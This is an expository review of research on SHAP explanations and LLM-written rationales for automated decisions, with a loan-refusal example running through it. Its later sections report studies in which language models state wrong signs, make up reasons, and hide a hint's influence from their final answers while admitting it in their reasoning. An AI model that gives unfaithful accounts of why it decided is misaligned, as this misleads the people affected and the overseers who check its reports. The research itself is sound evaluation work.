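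People can trust one type of explanation more but find another more useful. In *Remember Non-Specialists?*, Nneke, Crockett and Latham (2025) gave people without technical knowledge one training session on SHAP and then showed them explanations of a cancer diagnosis model. Participants trusted SHAP more than explanations based on examples, but 81% thought the examples were more useful.

### Agreeing with wrong predictions

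There is some evidence that clinicians who find SHAP easy to use still accept predictions they should question. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, watched a training video and then each reviewed the cases of ten real COVID-19 patients. A model had predicted whether each patient needed to be in hospital or could go home. For every patient, the doctors saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and the output of a Bayesian network, a second model built to be interpretable.

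SHAP was the most popular method overall, mainly for its simplicity. The two doctors who thought aloud during the task each spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart, compared with more than 30 on a tree. Preferences depended partly on specialty, with infectious-disease specialists choosing SHAP in 72% of cases and emergency doctors in 44%. One emergency doctor said the trees resembled the mental flowcharts used in emergency medicine.

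The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of the predictions were wrong, so they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Experience did not seem to protect them from this mistake, as doctors with more years in their specialty tended to agree more often.

The study doesn't show that SHAP was responsible for this. The doctors gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations, and no group saw the predictions without explanations. The doctors also saw the five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have built up their trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic. The interviews suggested that many of the predictions counted as wrong were borderline cases, so a careful doctor could reasonably have agreed with some of them.

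### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

To find out whether a SHAP chart helps, researchers need to compare it with the model's score alone. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticises an experiment by Lundberg's group for leaving out this comparison. In the experiment, five anaesthetists used patient records to detect the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a system that provided predictions and SHAP attributions than with their own knowledge alone, but the whole improvement might have come from the predictions.

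*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of explanations separately from the effect of the model's score. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases in three stages. They saw only the data about each purchase, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method.

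The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the data. Adding the model's score made them faster but much less accurate. All three explanation methods recovered some, but not all, of the lost accuracy. SHAP therefore looks helpful compared with the score alone but harmful compared with no model. One possible reason is that the analysts' job was to review purchases the model was uncertain about, so its score may have added little to what they could see for themselves.

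Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new purchases, and changed several things that had made the original unrealistic.

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | accept or reject | accept, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of decisions | accuracy | money lost through mistakes |
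| Purchases per condition | 200 to 300 | 500 |
| Sham explanations | none | random and irrelevant ones |

The change of measure matters because an analyst's mistakes, like the lender's, have different costs, but accuracy counts them all equally. A fraudulent purchase costs the shop more the larger it is, and a rejected honest customer may pay another way or never come back. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave each kind of mistake a weight, multiplied it by the value of the purchase, and divided the total loss by the revenue the shop would have earned from perfect decisions.

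With these changes, there was no evidence that any of the three explanation methods improved the analysts' performance. The sham explanations were a useful addition because real explanations should do better than random ones if their content matters. But both experiments tested the same three people, so neither can show how fraud analysts in general would respond.

### Eight versions of SHAP in one experiment

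Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a broader test in which 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well. The cases came from five datasets on payment fraud, two kinds of credit, income and the health of pregnant women. For each case, participants judged whether there was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

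Each explanation was a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, calculated with one of eight versions of Shapley values. Control cases had no explanation. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are compared with the control cases, and clarity with the average explanation.

| How the version fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
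|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average of each feature | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values within a range (uniform) | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Past cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Past values, each feature sampled separately (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Past cases similar to this one (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different output (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
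| Past cases with a particular output (filtered conditional) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but the average-based, conditional and counterfactual versions significantly raised confidence. If someone felt strongly confident in half of the cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to about 61%. The evidence for higher confidence is clear for only those three versions, although the paper's summary calls the rise consistent.

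The accuracy results are compatible with moderate effects in either direction. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, the standard error for the conditional version means their accuracy with it could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 81%. The charts may therefore have been useful, but the experiment provides no reason for people to feel more confident when they see one.

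Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this extra confidence could lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment did not show this happening, and participants who felt more confident did not clearly make more mistakes. The danger may be greater in a workplace, where a confident analyst might close a case instead of looking for more information. Participants in the experiment had to decide every case from the information on the screen.

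Participants got faster as they reviewed more cases, but not more accurate. The professional analysts were no more accurate than the other participants, though only one of the five datasets involved fraud.

Together, the three fraud studies give little reason to expect SHAP charts to improve decisions. Jesus and colleagues found that explanations improved accuracy compared with the score alone, but this gain did not appear in the more realistic follow-up or in the larger experiment. The three studies are not fully independent, because researchers from Feedzai worked on all of them.

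The larger experiment also tested whether technical measures of explanation quality, such as the deletion test for faithfulness, could predict people's reactions. Explanations that scored better on these measures did not seem clearer to people or make them more confident. A chart can reflect a model accurately without being easy to read, so this result does not necessarily mean the measures are faulty. But a lender that chose its SHAP version by technical tests alone could not assume that its loan officers would understand the charts.

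People were even less confident when a few features accounted for most of the attribution, which is surprising because designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. In Brown and colleagues' survey, 30 of the 39 clinicians wanted to see only the most important features. The two findings may be compatible because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues always showed four bars. When one bar was long and the others were tiny, participants may have felt they had little information to base a decision on.

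It is also hard to tell how much of the effect came from the bars, because participants saw them alongside the model's score, its percentile and short sentences that the software generated from the attributions, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Someone who felt more confident might have studied the chart or only read the sentence.

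## How a natural-language rationale is produced

Software produces some of the simplest rationales by taking a feature from a chart and putting its name and value into a fixed pattern. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' experiment, participants read sentences of this kind beside the charts, such as "Age value of 70 is high". A lender that wants something more readable can give the attributions to a language model and ask for an explanation in prose. The lender can also have a language model make the prediction and explain it, without calculating any attributions.

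### Fixed sentences

A template is a sentence with gaps for the names and values of features. The software usually orders the features by importance and fills in a sentence for each. The text is easy to control but often stiff and unnatural, as Cedro and Martens (2026) point out in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*.

With reason codes, there are no gaps to fill. Staff write a list of sentences in advance, one for each feature that could count against an applicant, and give each sentence a code. The lender in the loan case might use this list:

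| Code | Feature | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Long loan | The loan you asked for is too long. |
| R2 | Low balance | The balance in your account is too low. |
| R3 | Blemished credit history | Your credit history shows missed payments. |

The software discards any feature that lowered the risk, sorts the rest by the size of their attributions and prints the sentences for the first two. The applicant therefore receives R1 and R2.

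Anyone with the attributions can check whether the software chose the right codes. But the wording comes from whoever wrote the list, and here both sentences are too strong. Changing either the loan or the balance would be enough for approval, so neither is unacceptable in itself. "Your low balance raised your estimated risk" would be more accurate.

The codes also depend on the reference data, as the attributions do. With the low-balance reference applicant, R2 would disappear from the letter.

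### Giving the attributions to a language model

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, introduced a method called XAIstories. For data in tables, they trained random forests to make predictions about football matches, school results and German loan applicants, and calculated the SHAP values with TreeSHAP. They then sent GPT-4 a prompt with four parts:

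1. A description of the dataset, its features and the outcome to predict.
2. An explanation of how SHAP works, with the model's prediction and whether it had turned out to be correct.
3. A request for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the model could have made this prediction. GPT-4 had to use the largest SHAP values, cover only the most important features, end with a summary and write no more than eight sentences.
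4. A table with the value and SHAP value of every feature.

A lender could not copy the second part exactly, because nobody knows whether a new applicant will default. The third part is a bigger concern because it requires plausibility, not faithfulness. In the story Martens and colleagues publish about a refused applicant, GPT-4 correctly names the overdrawn account as the largest factor. It also places the applicant in "their own house", although the table in the prompt listed the housing as rented.

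*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) lets users set the rationale's style by providing examples. Its narrator, which runs on GPT-4o, receives a short instruction, a note on what the model predicts, and a list of the most influential features with their values and SHAP values. For one house, the list showed that a living area of 2,090 square feet had added $16,382.07 to the predicted price and a second floor of 983 square feet had added $16,216.99. The rationale rounded these to about $16,400 and $16,200 and put both in one sentence.

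With only these instructions, the narrator tended to write long, technical sentences, and once reported a price increase in "units". Users therefore also write about three to five sample rationales for it to imitate. The samples greatly improved the style but made the content somewhat less accurate.

### Grading the result

Explingo also has a grader, a separate GPT-4o prompt that compares each rationale with the SHAP values it was generated from. The grader scores accuracy, completeness and fluency, while a formula based on word count scores conciseness.

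| Measure | What earns a high score | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Every value, contribution and direction in the text is correct | 0 or 1 |
| Completeness | The text includes every listed feature, its value and its direction | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Fluency | The style matches the user's samples | 0 to 4 |
| Conciseness | The text has few words for the number of features | 0 to 4 |

A rationale can omit a feature and still be accurate, so accuracy and completeness need separate scores. Zytek and colleagues had a language model grade each rationale five times and averaged the grades. To test the accuracy grades, they wrote 50 rationales, some with deliberate mistakes, and the grades matched people's judgements on 96% of them. A lender could set a minimum score and show the ordinary chart whenever a rationale fell below it. Generating and grading a rationale cost about 0.38 cents, so price is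 unlikely to stop a lender from doing this for every applicant.

The grader had trouble with comparative words. Some rationales described a computer file as "larger", and Zytek and colleagues suspect that the grader marked this as inaccurate because it had no information about the sizes of other files. The narrator didn't have that information either, so it had no basis for calling a file large.

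One solution is to put comparison figures in the prompt. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) gave the language model each important feature's average over the training data. The rationale can then accurately describe a football team's eight shots at goal as low, because the average was 12.3. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), a study of whether rationales differ between social groups, used averages or distributions for accepted applicants only.

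| Part of the prompt | Martens and colleagues | Zytek and colleagues | Van den Bulck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | dataset, features and outcome | short note on what the model predicts | dataset, outcome, predicted probability and decision threshold |
| Meaning of SHAP | explained | note on how to read the list | explained |
| Person's values | all features | most influential features | all features, with figures for accepted people where available |
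| SHAP values | all features | most influential features | three largest |
| Style | up to eight sentences, with a summary | imitates the user's samples | up to 250 words, addressed to the person, without SHAP numbers |

The comparisons in a rationale do not always use the same reference group as the attributions. In a rationale that Van den Bulck and colleagues print, an applicant learns that his 48-month loan is much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. But they calculated the attributions with TreeSHAP, which normally fills in absent features from all the training cases, including people the lender would refuse. The statement about approved applicants is true, but it would not explain the size of the attribution for loan length.

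### Explanations from the model that made the prediction

A lender could also give the whole application to a language model and ask whether the applicant will default and why. The answer is a self-explanation. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. If the verdict comes first, the written reasons cannot have influenced it. If the reasons come first, they become part of the text from which the model produces the verdict, so they may influence it, but the model might have produced the same verdict without them.

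For a narrated attribution, the lender can check whether the long loan really had the largest SHAP value. A self-explanation has no SHAP values to check against, but the lender can test it by changing the application. If the rationale cites the length of the loan, the lender can submit the same application with a short loan and see whether the decision changes. A change would show that the length mattered, but not that it mattered for the reason stated in the rationale.

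A language model can also explain another model's prediction without any attributions. Martens and colleagues call these explanations LLMstories and compared them with XAIstories on photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. The classifier had labelled one photograph of a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud in the photograph changed the label. Without the information about the cloud, GPT-4 explained the label by the lighthouse's long shape against the sky. When given that information, it suggested that the cloud might look like the trail of a missile launch.

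Both accounts are plausible, but only the second mentions the cloud, which the blurring test showed to matter. The cloud's resemblance to a missile trail is a guess generated by GPT-4, and the test provides no evidence for it.

Zytek and colleagues warn that explanations written without a method such as SHAP risk being inaccurate. The risk may depend on what else the language model is given. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues cite evidence that a language model can write faithful explanations without SHAP values if it is given carefully selected examples of predictions from the model it is explaining.

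### What people expect from an explanation

Language models can write about a prediction much as people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people do this. He distinguishes attribution, which is identifying an event's causes, from explanation, which also involves choosing some of them and conveying them to someone.

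People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. In Miller's example, someone asks an imaginary program why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and it replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but one difference is enough to answer the question. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that such questions are often easier to answer, because the explainer only has to understand the difference between two cases, not the causes they share.

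A refused applicant wants to know why the lender did not approve her. A written rationale can explain this directly by comparing her with approved applicants, but with a SHAP chart she has to work out what the base value means.

People also rarely expect an explanation to list every cause, and are used to choosing one or two from many. A prompt that limits the rationale to the three largest SHAP values only roughly imitates this selection. The feature with the largest attribution may be one the applicant already knew about or cannot change, and a loan officer explaining the refusal in person might spend more time on a feature with a smaller attribution.

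According to Miller, citing causes is more effective than citing probabilities, and a statistical generalisation is unsatisfying without a causal explanation. If the lender tells the applicant that 70 of 100 past borrowers like her defaulted, that may be correct, but she will probably still want to know why they did. The SHAP values do not contain that reason, so the person or language model writing the rationale is under pressure to supply a cause from somewhere else.

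Explanation is social, and people adapt their explanations to what they think the listener believes. A refusal letter allows little of this adaptation. Zytek and colleagues see written rationales as a first step towards conversations in which people ask follow-up questions.

Prose also replaces variable names with everyday words. Van den Bulck and colleagues instruct the language model to work feature names naturally into the text instead of copying them. This helps readers who have never seen the dataset, but the new wording can change the meaning. If "low balance" became "you have no savings", the sentence might be false, because the applicant could have savings at another bank.

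### Descriptions and stories

Cedro and Martens draw on this research to distinguish descriptions from narratives. A description restates the features and their SHAP values one by one, while a narrative connects them. In their description of one loan applicant, her age of 22 is the second most important feature, with a SHAP contribution of −0.12. In their narrative about the same applicant, her age "acts as the strongest counterweight" to the size of the loan she wants.

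One set of guidelines has four rules for narratives. The text should have a beginning, middle and end joined by connecting words. It should identify causes and effects, avoid list-like repetition, and use a varied vocabulary with active verbs.

They also propose ways to measure these qualities. One uses perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. Shuffling the sentences should raise the perplexity of a connected story more than that of a list:

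(perplexity after shuffling − perplexity before) / perplexity before

For the narrative about the 22-year-old, this is (22.89 − 15.10)/15.10 = 0.52. For the description, it is (6.49 − 4.65)/4.65 = 0.40.

A connected story can suggest things the attributions do not contain. In Cedro and Martens' narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the loan amount and then turns to the applicant's age, but the attributions provide no evidence that the model considered the amount first.

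The measure of cause and effect counts 19 phrases such as "as a result" and "due to", and adjusts the count for how quickly the text becomes predictable. Adding "therefore" to a sentence can improve the score whether or not the connection is true, so a lender would have to check the connections separately.

A faithful rationale can describe what caused the model's output. The lender can check "The long loan raised the estimate" by running the model again with a shorter loan, but that wouldn't show whether long loans make people default.

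### The loan refusal told twice

The following rationale for the loan case uses only the attributions, the base value and the lender's limit:

> The model estimates a 70% risk that you would default, and we refuse applications above 40%. We compared you with an applicant who wanted a short loan and had a healthy balance and a blemished credit history. The estimate for that applicant was 30%. Your long loan added 27.5 percentage points, your low balance added 22.5, and your clean credit history subtracted 10.

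The next version reads more like something a loan officer might say. Statements with no source in the numbers are in bold.

> We refused your application because the model estimates a 70% risk that you would default, and our limit is 40%. The length of the loan raised the estimate the most. **Long loans strain a budget.** Your low balance also raised it. **You would have little to fall back on if your income dropped.** Your clean credit history lowered the estimate, but not by enough.

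Before interest, a $12,000 loan costs $500 a month over two years but only $250 a month over four, so the longer loan puts less strain on a monthly budget. The rationale "long loans strain a budget" may therefore be backwards, although most people would readily accept it. Long loans could still go with more defaults because there is more time for something to go wrong, or because people whose budgets are already tight choose them for the low payments. The attribution of +0.275 is compatible with all of these explanations.

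The difference matters if the applicant acts on the explanation. Halving the loan's term might get her approved, but it would also double her monthly payments before interest, and if her budget is already tight, she could be more likely to default. The added sentence could also mislead a loan officer. An officer who knew that the applicant could easily afford the higher payments might override the model because of a claim that nobody had tested.

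Language models add claims about why features mattered partly because researchers ask for them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instructed their model to suggest why each feature could have contributed as it did. They call these suggestions assumptions, meaning general knowledge that nobody can check against the SHAP values. For example, a rationale might state that a football team's many fouls lowered its chance of an award because people do not appreciate aggressive play. A reader can use the SHAP values to check whether the fouls lowered the prediction, but not what people think of aggressive play.

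The rationale about the 48-month loan contains similar additions. It presents the applicant's low balance as a sign of "limited financial cushion", which may be true but is not in the data. Van den Bulck and colleagues still scored this rationale as fully faithful, because their measure covers only the feature values, the direction and ranking of the main features, and the predicted probability.

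The rationale also advises the applicant to ask for a much shorter loan, perhaps for a smaller amount, and to build up the balance before reapplying. The prompt required advice about what to do next but included no predictions for any changed application. It also left out the SHAP value for the loan amount, because the amount was not among the top three features. The language model therefore had no information about whether the amount had counted against the applicant.

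A lender can fix this by giving the language model more information. In the loan case, the prompt could include the loan model's predictions for a short loan and for a healthy balance, so that the applicant could learn from the rationale that either change would be enough. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use a second language model to extract the remaining assumptions from the finished text, one for each feature. They do this for research, but a lender could use the same step to find sentences like "long loans strain a budget" and delete them before sending the letter.

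## Where a rationale departs from the model

A lender can compare a narrated attribution with the SHAP values it came from before sending it to an applicant. Staff could check a few letters by hand but not thousands, so researchers have automated the comparison, but self-explanations need other tests.

### Checking a rationale against its SHAP values

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues designed a two-step check. First, a second language model reads the rationale and lists each feature's importance rank, sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction) and value. This model does not see the SHAP values, so it cannot copy the answers from them. Then a simple rule compares the list with the SHAP table.

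Suppose the applicant in the loan case received this rationale:

> We refused your application mainly because of the low balance in your account. The long loan you asked for also raised your estimated risk, and so did your credit history.

| Feature | Rank: text / SHAP | Sign: text / SHAP | Value: text / application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 1 / 2 | + / + | low / low |
| Loan | 2 / 1 | + / + | long / long |
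| Credit history | 3 / 3 | + / − | none given / clean |

The rationale gets a separate score for ranks, signs and values:

accuracy = correct entries / entries found in the text

The rank accuracy is 1/3, because swapping two features counts as two errors. The sign accuracy is 2/3. The value accuracy is 2/2, since the text omits whether the credit history is clean or blemished. The wrong sign is probably the worst mistake for the applicant, because she might spend months trying to repair a clean credit history.

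Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested the check by shuffling the SHAP values among the features and having a language model write 60 rationales from the shuffled tables. The check flagged all 60, along with 8 of 60 rationales that the researchers had written themselves from correct tables. Only one of those eight was a false alarm. The other seven contained mistakes or were too ambiguous to score, so people also make errors when they turn SHAP values into prose.

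In the same 2024 experiments, four language models gave the right sign for at least 96% of features, and were equally accurate on values. They were less accurate on ranks, with 82% right in the worst run. A whole letter is more likely to contain an error than a single feature is. If each sign has a 96% chance of being right and the errors are independent, about 15% of rationales with four features will have at least one wrong sign.

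### Signs that contradict common sense

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also reversed the sign of every SHAP value and the order of the features before passing them to the language models. The models had to explain, for example, why scoring five goals made a football team less likely to win an award. If they had followed their instructions as well as before, only about 4% of the signs in their rationales would have matched the original table. Between 15% and 31% did, because the models had often replaced a strange sign with a sensible one.

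In this experiment, the sensible signs happened to be the true ones. But a real SHAP table can contain strange signs, as in the SHAP documentation's capital gain example, and a rationale that replaced a strange sign with a sensible one could hide a fault in the prediction model.

### Having critics correct the drafts

If a lender can detect errors automatically, it can also have a language model rewrite the faulty drafts. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested this on 100 rationales about loans, exam results, football awards, diabetes and strokes. Their system repeats up to four steps:

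1. An evaluator extracts the ranks, signs and values from the draft and reports any mismatch with the SHAP table.
2. In some versions, a critic adds instructions for fixing each error.
3. In some versions, a coherence agent suggests how to make the text flow better.
4. A narrator rewrites the draft.

The table shows how many of the 100 rationales the evaluator still marked as faulty after two rewrites. All versions started from the same drafts, 30 of which the evaluator running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had marked as faulty.

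| Language model | Evaluator only | With a critic | With a critic and a coherence agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

Claude and GPT-5 could usually work out the correction from an error report without instructions, because the prompt still contained the SHAP table. The other three models did much better with instructions. Further rewrites brought little improvement for most models. In a separate run with up to ten rounds, only Llama needed more than two rewrites to get close to its best result.

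The coherence agent undid much of the progress. Some of its suggestions grouped similar features, which disrupted their ranking, and others changed a feature's sign to fit common sense. A lender that asks for smoother letters may therefore get less accurate ones unless it repeats the check after the last edit.

Some of the remaining errors were false alarms. A rationale about a football team described one feature as "slightly" improving the team's chances and another as giving a "minor" boost, so the evaluator could not reliably tell which mattered more. An applicant would have the same difficulty. In one version, Claude solved this by calling the features the second and third most important.

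The results may exaggerate the benefit. He and Martens generated four sets of drafts and used the worst set, to leave more room for improvement. The same language model also wrote, checked and scored the rationales, so an error the evaluator missed would be neither corrected nor counted. He and Martens left missed errors out of their analysis because Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had found none. But that test used shuffled tables, which probably produced more obvious errors than a good language model makes by itself.

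### What a perfect score leaves out

A rationale can score 100% and still give causes that nobody has tested, as the letter about the 48-month loan did. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable claims of this kind by their perplexity, which should be higher for strange claims because a language model assigns them a lower probability. For example, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they rewrote 47 claims to make them less reasonable, the perplexity rose for all but five.

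The method failed on claims that language models had written to justify the reversed SHAP values. The claims' perplexity did not consistently rise, and for two of the four models it fell. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues think the models made the text sound as plausible as possible, which would hide the problem from this test. Perplexity was also uninformative when He and Martens tried it. Even if it worked better, it would measure how familiar a claim sounds, so "Long loans strain a budget" would probably pass easily.

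The check can also miss omissions, because it scores only the features mentioned in the text. If the lender wrote "We refused your application mainly because you asked for a long loan", the rank, sign and value would all be right, even though the letter left out the low balance. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore measured completeness separately. Rationales from their three larger language models included almost all of the three most important features, and those from the two smaller models included 94% and 97%.

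The check cannot detect faults in the attributions, because it uses the SHAP table as the correct answer. A letter could still get a perfect score if it left out the applicant's balance because the reference applicant also had a low one, or if it told her that a short loan would lower her risk by only 27.5 percentage points.

### Different explanations for different groups

Errors in rationales could also affect some groups more than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues at the University of Antwerp tested this for 400 people with an unfavourable prediction, 100 from each of four datasets.

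| Dataset | Prediction | Decision to explain | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | bad credit risk | loan refused | sex, age, foreign worker |
| Saudi employees | will leave the company | promotion refused | gender, age, health issues |
| Portuguese students | will fail the year | compulsory remedial classes | sex, age, health |
| Law school applicants | will fail the bar exam | admission refused | gender, race |

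The prediction models did not use the protected attributes, and the prompt stated this. Five language models wrote a rationale for each person under three conditions: with the protected attributes disclosed, with them withheld, and with the value of one changed.

Suppose women receive less accurate letters than men. Changing the gender label in the prompt helps identify the cause. If a woman's letter becomes more accurate when the prompt labels her as a man, the label is the cause. If it stays equally inaccurate, the cause is probably something else in her file, such as her work experience.

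The language models differed greatly in accuracy. The table gives averages across all four datasets with the attributes disclosed.

| Language model | Values | Signs | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

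In 86% of the sign errors, the rationale presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. The two small models did this with more than half of the favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude. In the German data, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk but sounds like a weakness, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. In the loan case, the clean credit history would be the feature most likely to be misdescribed this way, because it lowered the risk of an applicant whom the lender refused.

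Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant gaps in faithfulness, none of them with Claude or GPT-4.1. The gaps came from the values of ordinary features. For example, having one to five years of experience always counted in Saudi employees' favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because more experience sounds better. This amount of experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%), so GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

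In other cases, none of the three main features supported the bad decision, and the language model made up a reason. This was more common for students in poor health (44%) than for those in good health (25%). For students who had never failed a class, two of the models generated rationales that mentioned past challenges. When the prompt left out health, Ministral's sign accuracy was 75% for students in good health and 56% for those in poor health. Mistral Large's was 92% and 83%.

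Gaps in coverage (what the rationale mentions) came mainly from the protected attributes themselves. There were 34 significant gaps of this kind, half of them in Claude's rationales. When Claude knew the law school applicants' race and gender, it often added that these had played no part in the decision. It did so for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants.

Each rationale had a limit of 250 words, so the disclaimer took space from the explanation. For non-white applicants, Claude's rationales mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when race was disclosed, compared with 28.0% when it was withheld. GPT-4o mini mentioned health to 28% of students in poor health, and in nearly half of these cases it wrongly claimed that their health affected the outcome.

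For sentiment, Van den Bulck and colleagues counted positive and negative words:

sentiment = (positive − negative) / (positive + negative)

A rationale with 14 positive and 6 negative words scores (14 − 6)/20 = 0.40. Six gaps in this score were significant, and five of them came from the protected attribute. The exception was in Ministral's rationales, which were more negative about women's loan applications than men's even when the prompt labelled the women as men (0.03, compared with 0.12 for actual men).

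The next table shows what happened when the researchers gave people in the first group the label of the second.

| Measure | First group | Second group | First group with the second group's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign for the top feature (GPT-4o mini, employees) | aged 21–30: 34% | aged 31 or over: 67% | 32% |
| Disclaimer about race and gender (Claude, law) | non-white: 38% | white: 12% | 10% |
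| Mention of health (GPT-4o mini, students) | poor health: 28% | good health: 2% | 0% |
| Sentiment (GPT-4.1, students) | girls: 0.44 | boys: 0.37 | 0.36 |

In the first row, the new label made almost no difference, so the errors came from the younger employees' other features. In the remaining rows, the result moved to about the level of the second group.

Some departures from the model matter more than others. A rationale that gives the wrong sign for the main feature gives someone a false reason for the decision. The difference in sentiment between girls and boys is only 0.07, less than the effect of changing one word from positive to negative in a text with 20 positive or negative words. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not test whether readers notice these differences.

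Withholding protected attributes removed most of the gaps in coverage and sentiment but not the gaps in faithfulness, and it sometimes caused new errors. For Saudi women, GPT-4o mini stated 95.6% of values correctly with the protected attributes and 84.2% without them. Only the two most expensive models, Claude and GPT-4.1, showed no significant gaps between groups when the attributes were withheld. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller gaps. Still, a lender has good reason both to use a language model that makes few errors and to leave out any personal details that the prediction model did not use.

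### Looking for influences that a self-explanation omits

If a language model makes the decision itself, researchers can look for unfaithful explanations by adding something to the input that should not matter. For example, a loan officer might write "I expect we'll refuse this one" at the top of an application, and the lender could submit it with and without the note. If the note changes the verdict from approval to refusal, but the rationale mentions only the long loan and the low balance, the rationale is unfaithful because it omits the note's effect.

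*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes an influential test published in 2023 by Turpin and colleagues. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example by suggesting an answer or by giving earlier examples in which the answer was always A. They then checked whether the model's step-by-step reasoning mentioned the hint that had changed its answer. The reasoning could instead argue plausibly for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

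According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that reasoning models also left the influence of hints out of their reasoning, even though they write out a long chain of thought before answering.

*Lie to Me* extends the test to several families of models and compares the reasoning with the final answer that a user would read.

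| Model | Reasoning that mentions the hint | Final answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These three models had the most extreme gaps, so the figures do not describe reasoning models in general. They do show that a model's reasoning can contain a faithful account that its explanation leaves out. If a lender used one of these models and sent applicants only the final text, staff could find the influence of the officer's note in the reasoning, but an applicant could not find it in her letter.

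It is hard to decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. *Lie to Me* reports that 69.7% of the responses were faithful when scored by one language model, and 82.6% when scored by a combination of keyword patterns and another language model. The two methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to the user's opinion or to consistency. Small differences between models in such tests may therefore reflect the scoring method.

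A hint test also works only if the hint changes the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests therefore become less useful as models improve, because hints change stronger models' answers less often. If the officer's note does not affect the model's decision, the test cannot show whether the rationale would have disclosed the note's influence. The same model's rationales could still give false reasons for decisions that depend on income or age.

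### Predicting decisions from the explanation

A different approach is to apply the counterfactual simulation test that Hase and Bansal used to models that explain themselves.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people and language models on yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered question, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations improved both groups' predictions.

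Explanations from three models improved the language models' predictions by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. Explanations written after the answer helped at least as much as reasoning written before it. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model even when it did not influence the answer. But the questions tested general knowledge, so part of the benefit may have come from facts in the explanation that also applied to the altered question.

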